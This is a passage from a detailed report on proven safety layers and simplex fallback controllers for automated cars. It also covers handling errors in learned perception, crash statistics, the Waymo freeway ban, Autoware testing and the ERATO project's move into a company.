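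The combination has two guarantees:

- The strong guarantee applies if the front car always stays above the minimum speed. C then never fails and P₂ never runs, so everything proved about P₁ is still true. The car reaches the target without a collision.
- The weak guarantee applies if the front car may slow down. C can then fail at any time, so the proof must show that P₂ is safe from the moment of the interruption. This is true because P₁ always keeps the RSS distance, which is the condition P₂ needs. The car stops without a collision, but perhaps before the target.

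Engineers can thus combine two rules without redoing the main proof of either. They only have to check that the second rule's condition is true whenever the first can be interrupted.

The definition of the five-part statements seems to contain a slip. As printed, it requires Q whenever the program finishes, even if A has failed. This would make the strong guarantee in the example false, because a car that falls back to P₂ may stop before the target. Eberhart and colleagues presumably meant to require Q only if A stays true.

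### The two guarantees for the pull-over

For the pull-over, the fallback from the goal-aware rule to the distance rule also has a strong and a weak guarantee. If the other cars keep a constant speed, the car stops at the chosen point without a collision. If they change speed, the car still keeps the RSS distance from the cars ahead.

When the car is about to change lanes towards the shoulder, the switching condition also checks the RSS distance in the next lane. Within a lane, the gap to the car ahead changes gradually, so the decision module can react before the gap becomes too small. But a lane change suddenly puts the car behind a different one, which may be very close.

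The weak guarantee still assumes that the other cars stay between the legal minimum and maximum speeds. If the minimum is above zero, this excludes a car ahead that brakes to a stop, although the ordinary distance rule was designed for that case. The guarantee also assumes that every car behind keeps a safe distance. Taken literally, this assumption also fails if the subject vehicle itself causes the short gap by merging too closely. The weak guarantee includes no goal, so the subject vehicle may stop in the passing lane.

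The goal-aware controller may drive only while the other cars' acceleration is exactly zero. Real drivers vary their speed slightly all the time, so the second baseline controller would take over almost immediately. A practical version would have to allow small changes in speed, and the goal-aware rule would then need a new proof that covers them.

### Endless switching

In a simple fallback, control switches only once. In a simplex architecture it can also switch back, so the two controllers might alternate forever. For example, the planner might accelerate until the gap is almost too small, the baseline controller brake until the gap has recovered, and the planner then accelerate again. The car would never hit anything, but it might never complete its manoeuvre.

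Eberhart and colleagues therefore first prove partial correctness, which covers everything except that the program finishes. The car has no collision, and if the manoeuvre ends, the car has reached its goal. They then offer two ways to ensure that it does end:

- A counter records how often the baseline controller has taken over. Once the number exceeds a limit N, the baseline controller keeps control until it has finished.
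- A timer makes the baseline controller drive for at least a time ε before it can return control, and allows no returns after a total time T. If ε is half a second and T is 60 seconds, control can return at most 120 times.

Both methods work by eventually keeping the advanced controller out, even if the road is clear.

The decision module uses two margins to reduce rapid switching around a single threshold, a small one for taking control away from a controller and a larger one for giving it back. With margins of 1 and 5 metres, for instance, the baseline controller takes over when the gap shrinks to 1 metre more than the RSS distance and returns control when the gap grows to 5 metres more. The small margin also ensures that the RSS condition is still true when the baseline controller starts.

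Margins slow the switching but do not limit the number of switches. The paper uses them in the layered design, for which it proves only partial correctness. This guarantee is weaker than that of the goal-aware rule alone, because it does not show that the car ever arrives. For example, a planner that crept forward more and more slowly might never reach the shoulder or trigger a switch.

### Simulations with Mazda's planner

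Eberhart and colleagues tested the layered design in simulation, with Mazda's prototype planner as the advanced controller. They asked three questions:

1. Does the car stay safe if the other cars change speed?
2. Does it reach the stopping point if they do not?
3. Can it still reach the stopping point if they do?

The researchers varied the stopping point, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when the other cars braked. There were no collisions, and the car reached the stopping point in every setting where the other cars did not brake. These results already follow from the proofs, so the simulations mainly check that the software matches the mathematics. The paper does not report the number of simulations, so it is hard to judge how thorough this check was.

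For the third question, the paper describes two runs. In both, the subject vehicle starts in the passing lane at position 0, travelling at 14 metres per second. Cars 1 and 2 start in the slow lane at −2 and 30 metres, and car 3 starts in the passing lane at 90 metres. All three travel at 10 metres per second until car 2 brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
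| Stopping point | 180 m | 120 m |
| Car 2 brakes | From 1 to 1.5 s | From 1.5 to 3.5 s |
| Car 2's speed after braking (calculated) | 8.5 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Subject vehicle merges | In front of car 1 | Behind car 1 |

In the first run, the goal-aware controller soon takes over from the planner and accelerates to merge in front of car 1. Car 2 then brakes, which violates the constant-speed assumption, so the second baseline controller takes over and brakes in the passing lane. When car 2 stops braking, the goal-aware controller regains control and completes its original plan, which is still safe.

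The second run begins similarly, but car 2 brakes for longer. By the time the goal-aware controller regains control, merging in front of car 1 is no longer safe, so the controller brakes, merges behind car 1 and reaches the stopping point.

The paper gives the braking period in the first run as 1 to 1.5 seconds, but later says car 2 finishes braking at 3.5 seconds. The earlier time is more likely correct, because the paper describes the two-second braking in the second run as longer. It also does not explain what car 2 does after braking. If car 2 stayed at 4 metres per second in the second run, car 1 would hit it within about four seconds unless car 1 also slowed down.

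The two runs show that the car can recover from an interruption and even change its plan, but they don't show how often this works. A learned planner might trigger the baseline controllers much more or less often than Mazda's conventional planner.

### Safety layers in commercial systems

Several companies now combine learned planners with separate safety checks. They have published much more about how these systems are organised than about what the checks guarantee.

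Shashua's *The Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Formal Model toward Safety Guarantees* presented Mobileye's RSS in 2018 as a way to keep planning errors out of mileage-based validation. Mobileye now relies heavily on learning for planning. According to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, it trains planning in simulation and can run a billion hours of training overnight. The RSS theorem still covers the trained planner only if the planner obeys the RSS rules.

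Mobileye also uses a statistical standard. aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises two principles from a Mobileye paper. The system must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it must not take unreasonable risks, where the provider discloses what it considers unreasonable. In May 2026, Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* blog that the testing company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for Level 4, at which a car drives itself under defined conditions without a human ready to take over.

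The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies driving software with two parallel systems. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the driver-assistance version in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end AI system runs alongside a "classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. This redundancy could help if the AI system misjudges a distance, because a decision module that used the same faulty measurement would make the same mistake.

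Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the software. From its name, this component might resemble a decision module. For robotaxis, NVIDIA describes its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions designed to stay within defined bounds. Such rules are much easier to verify than a neural network, but the description includes neither the rules nor a proof about them.

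NVIDIA's strongest certificate is for the core of its operating system, which meets ASIL D, the strictest level of ISO 26262, a standard for dealing with faults in a car's electronics. As NVIDIA explains in its safety report, another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. A reliable operating system can run the decision module on time, but the module's switching condition may still be wrong. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes simulation-based evaluation, inspections and outside assessments, but no theorem about collisions.

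The robotaxi company Waymo also rejects relying on a single learned model. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. A simplex architecture instead checks whether the current situation meets a condition, and has a proven response ready if that condition is about to fail. Waymo calls its layer a "hard backstop", but does not describe what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

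Waymo's layer is built with AI techniques such as reinforcement learning. This may help it assess situations for which there is no written rule, but it also means the proof of a simplex architecture does not cover it, because that proof requires a decision module that applies an exact condition correctly. The layer may also share some weaknesses with the planner. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's foundation model generates both the car's paths and signals for validating them. If the onboard system follows the same design, an error in the model could produce a dangerous path and also affect the check that should reject it.

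## Allowing for errors in learned perception

The guard around an unverified planner can handle the planner's mistakes, but it relies on perception for positions and speeds, which neural networks usually produce.

Suppose the subject vehicle travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary car. With the response time and braking rates of the earlier car-following example, it needs a gap of 59.1 metres to stop comfortably. If the network does not detect the car until it is 30 metres away, the guard does not brake before then. Even if the subject vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, it hits the car at about 6.5 metres per second.

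### A margin for measurement errors

Small errors in position and speed are much easier to handle. Suppose the measured gap is wrong by at most e metres, and the front car's measured speed v_f by at most u metres per second. In the worst case, the true gap is e metres shorter and the front car is u slower than measured, so it stops in less distance. Allowing for both in the distance formula raises the required gap by

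e + u(2v_f − u)/(2B),

where B is the front car's hardest braking rate.

Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* gives a sample requirement that limits errors to 25 centimetres in distance and 0.5 metres per second in speed. With both cars at 20 metres per second, the distance error adds 0.25 metres to the required gap and the error in the other car's speed adds 1.23, raising the gap from 34.1 to 35.6 metres. Errors of 2 metres and 2 metres per second would add 6.75 metres. An error of 0.5 metres per second in the subject vehicle's own speed adds 2.8 metres, but a car can measure its own speed without a neural network.

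The guarantee holds in full as long as the errors stay within these bounds, so engineers have to find out how large a neural network's errors can be.

### PURSS

Krzysztof Czarnecki's group at Waterloo worked on this question with Intel. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats perception as a form of measurement, which always has some uncertainty. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020), short for "perceptual uncertainty aware RSS", brings this uncertainty into RSS.

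An ordinary perception system reports one description of the surroundings, such as a car ahead moving at 30 metres per second. Under PURSS, the perception system reports a set of descriptions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Numbers become intervals, and a class such as "pedestrian" may become a broader one such as "pedestrian or cyclist". The automated car may take an action only if the RSS rules allow it for every description in the set.

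In an example from Salay and colleagues, the front car's measured speed is 30 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1. The interval is 29 to 31 at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 at 95%. With the earlier braking rates, assuming the lowest speed in the interval adds 3.7 metres to the required gap at 68% confidence and 7.25 metres at 95%. If the errors followed a normal distribution, an interval that missed the true speed only once in a billion times would add about 21 metres. Real errors may not follow that distribution so far from the average, and no practical test set is large enough to check.

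PURSS also shows that a misperception is dangerous only if it makes an unsafe action appear safe. For example, mistaking a standing pedestrian for a slowly walking one is harmless if the car must stop for both.

Engineers can therefore set different error limits for different perception tasks. In Czarnecki's example, the system may be wrong about whether something blocks the lane at most once in a billion times, and about whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle at most once in ten thousand times. The car has to stop if the system detects an obstruction but cannot classify it reliably, but it may follow if the system classifies the object as a vehicle with enough confidence.

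A guard that checks ten times a second would fail about every 17 minutes if its error rate were one in ten thousand, and about every three years if it were one in a billion. This assumes that errors in successive checks are independent, but a network that misjudges a car in one image will often misjudge it in the next. Czarnecki therefore wants uncertainty assessed over time and for all sensors together.

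PURSS needs calibrated uncertainty, meaning that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. PURSS also makes the car more cautious, and Salay and colleagues left the balance between safety and progress to future work. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) later extended RSS in a similar way, by limiting the probability that a car needs a larger safety distance than the one it applies.

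### Making a controller tolerate bounded errors

Adding an error margin to one formula is easy, but a controller that chooses among several actions may be unable to determine which one applies. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) presents an automated method for this problem. Researchers from Tokyo and Waterloo wrote the paper with funding from ERATO MMSD.

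Engineers start with an Event-B model of a controller that is safe with perfect perception and has exactly one applicable action in every state. They also specify which true states are possible for each perceived state. The method then works as follows:

1. It splits the state into a true and a perceived version. The controller chooses its action from the perceived state, but the action changes the true state, and safety depends on the true state.
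2. It finds the perceived states in which the controller cannot tell which original action applies. There, it allows only results that all the possibly applicable actions have in common. This succeeds if such a common result exists for every perceived state.
3. If step 2 fails, it lets the controller use an action outside the situation it was designed for. This succeeds if, for every perceived state, at least one action keeps all the possible true states safe.
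4. If step 3 also fails, engineers need better sensors or a weaker safety requirement.

Success in step 2 or 3 guarantees that the new controller is safe and always has an action available.

The case study is a pool heater that must keep the water between 30 and 40 °C. Suppose the thermometer can be wrong by 3 degrees and reads 29 when the water is at 32. The original controller may heat by 11 degrees and bring the water to 43. Given a reading of 29, the true temperature could be anything from 26 to 32, so the controller should heat by 4 to 8 degrees to be safe.

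Kobayashi and colleagues then added an energy-saving rule that limits changes to 4 degrees when the water is already warm enough. They asked how inaccurate a thermometer the heater could tolerate:

- Step 2 works for errors of up to 2 degrees. With an error of Δ, a reading of 30 − Δ could mean 30 − 2Δ, which requires heating by at least 2Δ. It could also mean exactly 30, where the limit is 4.
- Step 3 works for errors of up to 5 degrees, because the possible temperatures then span at most 10 degrees and still fit into the safe range. But the controller no longer always follows the energy-saving rule.

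Engineers can use such results to decide whether a better sensor is worth its price. But the heater is far simpler than a car, and the method handles only systems that change in separate steps. It also ignores probabilities, so it treats a very rare error the same as a common one.

### Missed and invented objects

A margin on the distance to a car, however large, does not help if perception misses the car. In principle, engineers could set the 2021 method to allow for a possible car on any apparently empty stretch of road, but then the only safe action would be to stand still. The "any" class in PURSS can represent doubt about whether the lane is blocked, but only if perception reports this doubt.

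If the perception system detects an object that isn't there, the guard brakes unnecessarily. This causes no collision if the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but frequent false alarms would make the car useless.

The two kinds of error therefore need separate requirements. Czarnecki gave an example in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* at an ERATO symposium. When a pedestrian is on the road within 10 metres, the system must locate them to within half a metre, and the probability that it fails to detect them must be at most one in a billion.

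### Confidence scores and failure monitors

In 2022, Hasuo mentioned confidence scores as one way to reduce the uncertainty from neural networks. A detector attaches such a score to each object it reports. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of the objects with a score of 0.8 are real.

Detectors are often overconfident. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found overconfidence in 3D detectors and showed that recalibration reduces it. But the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that calibration often breaks down when conditions change. A more basic problem is that a missed object has no confidence score. The guard needs the probability that the space ahead is empty, and *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors do not provide one.

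*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether a separate monitor could recognise a lidar detector's misses. The monitor uses the activity inside the detector's neural network over several frames to estimate whether the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide. The detector missed at least one in 15% of the 6,019 test frames.

They measured how often each method rated a frame with a missed object as more suspicious than a frame without one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best version of the monitor achieved 70%. Using the detector's highest confidence score achieved 44%, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more confidently detected ones.

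When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also raised false alarms in 76% of the frames without a miss. About four in five alarms would then be false. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better results for a monitor based on an STL formula. The monitor caught 29 of 31 perception failures in 100 difficult scenarios and raised no false alarms in 100 normal ones. These samples are small, and the paper gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the false-alarm rate, which could mean many unnecessary interventions in a day of driving.

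### Disagreement between sensors

Hasuo also mentioned comparing different sensors. If the lidar detects an object that the camera misses, the car can at least slow down. This fails when both miss it.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes and checked 187,544 labelled objects. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, shows how many objects both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

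| Distance | Both detect | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Both detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent, presumably because some objects, such as partly hidden ones, are hard for both to detect. Engineers therefore cannot multiply the two miss rates to show that a joint miss is extremely rare.

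The figures overstate the danger to a car because they count inaccurately located objects as missed and treat each frame separately, though a car missed in one frame may be detected in the next. Even so, a 5.2% miss rate within 10 metres is far higher than one in a billion.

Disagreement also does not show which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests comparing each sensor with a prediction from earlier moments. *AutoAgent0* (2026) looks for detected objects with too little lidar evidence and for groups of lidar points that match no detected object. It only flags these for inspection, which a vision-language model can do. If the model classifies an object as nonexistent, the system removes it from its list of detected objects, so an error could remove a real car.

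### Unfamiliar inputs

Another proposal is to detect scenes unlike the training data and drive more cautiously in them. Czarnecki concluded in slides from about 2019 that this was still far from useful in practice. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors, one that recognised new objects and unfamiliar behaviour and one that detected disagreement between perception models. Its developers have so far evaluated the monitors only separately and qualitatively.

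Even a perfect novelty detector would solve only part of the problem, because networks also miss ordinary cars in familiar scenes.

### Statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction derives error bounds from labelled examples, without assuming anything about how the network works. If engineers measure a detector's distance error in 99 examples, there is at least a 90% probability that the error in a new example will be no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 measured.

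The guarantee requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. A guarantee based on examples from sunny days may therefore not hold in a snowstorm. The guarantee is also an average over all objects, so it may fail for a particular group, such as cyclists.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to the boxes that detectors draw around objects. A box has four coordinates, so a 90% guarantee for the whole box requires 97.5% for each. Their main comparison used 90% for each coordinate, which guarantees only 60% for the box, and the actual figure was 69% to 75%. They also tested a detector on a dataset it was not trained on, but they calibrated the bounds on part of that dataset. A car that enters unfamiliar conditions has no labelled examples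 of those conditions to calibrate with. Above all, these bounds apply only to objects the detector has found.

A guarantee can cover missed objects if engineers calibrate the detection threshold, the score above which the system accepts an object. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) did this, aiming to miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. They used a general-purpose detector without retraining it for driving.

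With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate calibration for night scenes brought the miss rate back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Even if most of these lay outside the car's path, a guard that reacted to the rest would brake constantly. The car must also determine which conditions it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

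Between 11% and 18% of objects never appeared among the detector's candidates, however low the threshold. Calibration cannot recover these objects, so this detector could not meet a stricter limit such as 5%. A detector trained for night driving would probably do better, but the gap to Czarnecki's figure of one in a billion is very large.

Other researchers are trying to relax the exchangeability assumption. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) estimates how much of the guarantee is lost when conditions change, using unlabelled data from the new conditions. Taylor and colleagues note that an earlier correction depends on the distance between the old and new distributions, which is unknown in practice.

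### A second path without learning

Czarnecki concluded in the 2019 slides that machine learning could not yet provide the certainty needed for collision avoidance, but saw a use for it in anticipating risks further ahead. At the ERATO symposium, Czarnecki described a second perception path in Waterloo's research car, without machine learning. It used lidar to map which spaces contained a static obstacle, without identifying the obstacle. The symposium slides also mention a "plastic bag" problem, which is presumably that such a map cannot distinguish a harmless bag from something solid.

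*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly pairs learned perception with a safety layer that engineers can verify. It argues that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but provide no deterministic guarantee. A verified layer can provide that guarantee under stated assumptions, including that the sensor registers the obstacle.

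## What the evidence is worth when a vehicle has to be approved

Even a proven safety layer depends on conditions that no proof can establish, such as a working sensor. An authority deciding whether to approve an automated car therefore also needs other evidence. Its approval usually covers only certain roads, speeds and weather, which engineers call the car's operational design domain. NII Today gives the example of Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, where Japan's first approved Level 4 service uses seven-passenger vehicles on a fixed route.

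### What miles without a death can show

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, calculates how far a fleet must drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is roughly e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when n reaches 3/r. A fleet therefore has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the RAND researchers used the closely related binomial distribution.

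A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

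### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet's injury rate can be measured sooner than its death rate. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the comparison covers 271 million driverless miles.

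These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. With so many crashes, chance could move the 82% by only about three percentage points either way. The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more, and Loupia cautions that the result depends on the method. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

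This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where Waymo operates. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three in 271 million miles. It also became available only after authorities had let the cars carry passengers, so an assessor deciding whether to approve a new company's first car has no such record.

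### The freeway ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, despite their good crash record. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, apparently in the same incident.

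Waymo extended the pause to every area where it offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May, but the DMV noted that cars kept entering construction zones.

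A car that drives through a closure without hurting anyone does not add to an injury count or break a collision rule. It could keep every RSS distance from nearby vehicles and workers and still be somewhere it must not be. A car can also leave a safe gap on all sides while overtaking a patrol car that is holding back traffic.

Engineers could easily write the missing requirement, that the car is never in a closed area, as an STL formula. Perception is the difficult part, because the car has to identify closed lanes from cones, signs and flashing lights. The rule would also need a proper response, which might be to stop before the closure or, if the car has entered it by mistake, to leave without endangering the workers. A theorem about collisions covers none of this, so an assessor has to check the list of requirements as carefully as the proofs.

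### Testing Autoware against a careful driver

Scenario tests can reveal failures before a car carries passengers. Duong Dinh Tran, Takashi Tomita and Toshiaki Aoki of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) tested the open-source driving system Autoware in a study published in 2025. JAIST's *New Verification Framework Uncovers Safety Lapses in Self-Driving System Autoware* describes the three parts of their testing software. AWSIM-Script is a language for setting up traffic situations in a simulator, Runtime Monitor records each run, and AW-Checker analyses the recordings.

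The researchers tested Autoware in three kinds of situation from a Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association safety standard, in which another car cuts in, a car ahead changes lane, or a car ahead brakes suddenly. They compared it with the association's careful-driver benchmark, which Tran and colleagues later used to define avoidable crashes. Autoware did not consistently avoid collisions that the careful driver would have avoided. It did worst at high speed and when other cars moved sideways suddenly.

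The main cause appeared to be that Autoware often predicted other cars would change lanes slowly, so it braked too late when one moved across fast. Autoware also generally did better with lidar alone than with lidar and cameras combined. The researchers suspected that errors in the learned camera detector had made the combined estimate worse. A proof about planning would not have revealed this, because it takes the measurements as given.

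The study applies a different standard from RSS. Suppose the subject vehicle travels at 20 metres per second and another car cuts in 15 metres ahead at 15 metres per second. With the values from the car-following example, RSS requires a gap of about 45 metres, so the other driver has cut in recklessly and would be to blame for a crash. But the careful driver starts braking after 1.15 seconds, when the gap is about 9 metres, and even comfortable braking at 4 metres per second squared then leaves a gap of about 6 metres. An assessor would expect an automated car to avoid this crash, whoever was to blame. The fifth principle of RSS also requires this, but the collision theorem does not cover reckless cut-ins.

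A failure like Autoware's gives an assessor a specific reason to refuse approval or restrict the car's speed. A pass would have been weaker evidence, because the tests left out intersections and pedestrians and did not examine the effects of weather. The results may not apply to the customised versions of Autoware that some companies run on public roads. CREST, a JST programme separate from ERATO, funded the work. JST's *Formal Methods and Verification Tools for Next-generation Automotive System Platforms* lists Aoki as research director.

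### What a proof adds

A proof gives the assessor a list of assumptions to check. For the car-following rule with the earlier values, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|
| The front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared | Brake tests and recordings of traffic on the approved roads |
| The subject vehicle responds within 0.3 seconds | Timing measurements on the computer used in production |
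| It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more | Track tests with worn tyres and on wet roads |
| Errors in measured positions and speeds stay within set bounds | Labelled sensor data from the approved conditions |

Engineers can check some of these assumptions much faster than they can measure a death rate. If the car responds late in one in a thousand emergency stops, they will probably notice after a few thousand stops on a test track. The perception assumption is much harder to check, for the reasons given in the previous section.

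The argument can also be reused. JST's *Accelerating social acceptance of self-driving technology* points out that rules which apply to every make of car could serve as industry standards or traffic regulations. A second carmaker could rely on the existing proof of the distance formula and would only need new evidence that its own car meets the assumptions. With crash statistics, every company has to collect its own evidence from the beginning.

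In 2024 slides from NII, Hasuo contrasted "black-box safety" with explainable safety. Black-box safety means that a company asserts its product is safe, and outsiders can hardly examine or criticise the claim. With explainable safety, they can trace each step of the safety argument and dispute it. The contrast is fair when a company publishes only its conclusion, but less fair when crash data are published, because outsiders can check those too, as the insurance institute's study shows.

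Because most buyers will never read a proof, Hasuo proposes a "lawyer model", which JST's magazine described in a 2024 feature on his work at NII. Users would rely on specialists to examine the safety conditions and the proof, as people rely on lawyers for legal help. Manufacturers, regulators and standards bodies would accept the proof and certify the product. This works only if the specialists are independent of the manufacturer and examine the assumptions as well as the logic.

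The magazine also describes a game that the project built but has not released. The player drives the other cars and tries to keep an automated car from stopping at a certain point on the shoulder. In the recorded play the writer watched, the car stopped there safely every time. An assessor should give this little weight, because a player trying to block the car will not keep the constant speed that the goal-aware proof assumes.

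### A traffic law in mathematics

Hiroaki Takada, who compared RSS to a traffic law, told NII Today that mathematics may become the actual traffic law in the age of automated cars. Rules that help show who caused a crash could be valuable to manufacturers. Hasuo told JST's magazine that manufacturers cannot tell where their product liability ends because automated driving, unlike ordinary industrial products, has no agreed safety standard.

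But a crash can also happen when nobody has broken a rule, for example because a tyre bursts or the road is icier than the rule assumed. A court would then have to decide who should have foreseen the problem, which the theorem cannot determine. Takada doubted that any single tool could do everything. He noted that written rules are easier to understand than machine learning, but can become so complicated that people struggle to check them for mistakes and gaps.

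Takada sees many hurdles to wide use as long as automated cars share the road with bicycles and pedestrians. He did not list them, but likely ones are that pedestrians can turn around in one step, cyclists move between lanes and pavements, and small children cannot be parties to a mutual contract. Mobileye's rules do cover pedestrians, but the project's proofs for the pull-over and the intersection turn involve only cars. The statistical evidence on pedestrians and cyclists is further along than the proofs. According to Loupia, Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than for injury crashes overall.

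### Standards and JST's evaluation

Japan's carmakers played a large part in developing ISO 34502, the source of the 24 traffic disturbances. The project's formulas for these scenarios (National Institute of Informatics, 2024) came two years after the standard, so they help users apply it but are not part of its text.

RSS is more closely connected to IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard on the assumptions that safety models for automated driving make about other road users. JST reports that several companies were applying the original RSS to products and that it was part of the discussions about this standard. Hasuo's team also wanted to contribute to the standard, but neither JST nor NII reports that the goal-aware rules became part of it.

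The project developed a tool with a Japanese carmaker. In the first evaluation by its outside panel, JST called the tool a success for cooperation between universities and industry and said it would be a major contribution if the industry accepted it. JST also asked the researchers to assure the quality of their own software. This matters for approval because an assessor who relies on a testing or proof tool needs it to have no serious faults.

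By the second evaluation, the project had filed ten patent applications in Japan and six abroad. JST hoped for a consortium of companies and for an early indication of how the collection of rules would become systematic. Takada sat on the panel for both evaluations, so his praise in NII Today is not independent of the panel's grade.

### From the project to a company

JST also gave the project a grant from START, a programme that helps prepare university research to become the basis of companies. Hasuo planned a company for 2024 that would maintain and improve the project's software so that carmakers could use it long-term. That company appears to be Imiron, in Tokyo. Imiron's *Logic && Intelligence* states that leading researchers from ERATO MMSD founded the company.

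PR Times' *Imiron, Developer of Infrastructure to Ensure Safety for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Imiron raised 140 million yen in June 2026, in a round led by the investment firm DG Daiwa Ventures. Its product is SpecForge, which Imiron's *SpecForge User Guide* describes as an AI-powered tool for writing formal specifications. Users write requirements about behaviour over time in Imiron's language, Lilo, with help from a language model. According to raising.fi's *Imiron's Latest Funding Round*, they can also use the finished specifications as rules for monitoring a running system. The company is targeting robots and medical devices as well as cars. Its funding announcement names no carmaker as a customer.

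SpecForge builds more directly on the project's work on formulas than on its driving proofs, which makes commercial sense. Hasuo's 2024 slides describe formulas as the "light-weight" form of formal methods because engineers can benefit from them without modelling a whole car. A formula of fewer than ten lines can replace tens of hours of searching through driving logs. In the gas turbine study, an algorithm took three hours to do a tuning task that took experts seven working days. A collection of driving rules is much less useful to a company until the rules cover most of a journey and regulators recognise them.

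The academic work continues at NII's new centre, which had seven researchers, six doctoral students and two programmers in 2024. ASPIRE, a JST programme for international research, funds cooperation with the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. ERATO MMSD advertised posts of up to four and a half years to work with Bart Jacobs in Nijmegen, Joost-Pieter Katoen in Aachen and Sam Staton in Oxford.

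### Use by manufacturers

No source published by late 2026 shows that Mazda, Mitsubishi Electric or any other manufacturer uses the goal-aware rules or the project's test tools in production. NII Today describes the work with Mazda as joint research on how to build RSS into a car's controllers. Hasuo's slides list Mitsubishi Electric, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Toyota as partners in the work on formal specifications but mention no product. Companies may use such tools internally without announcing it.

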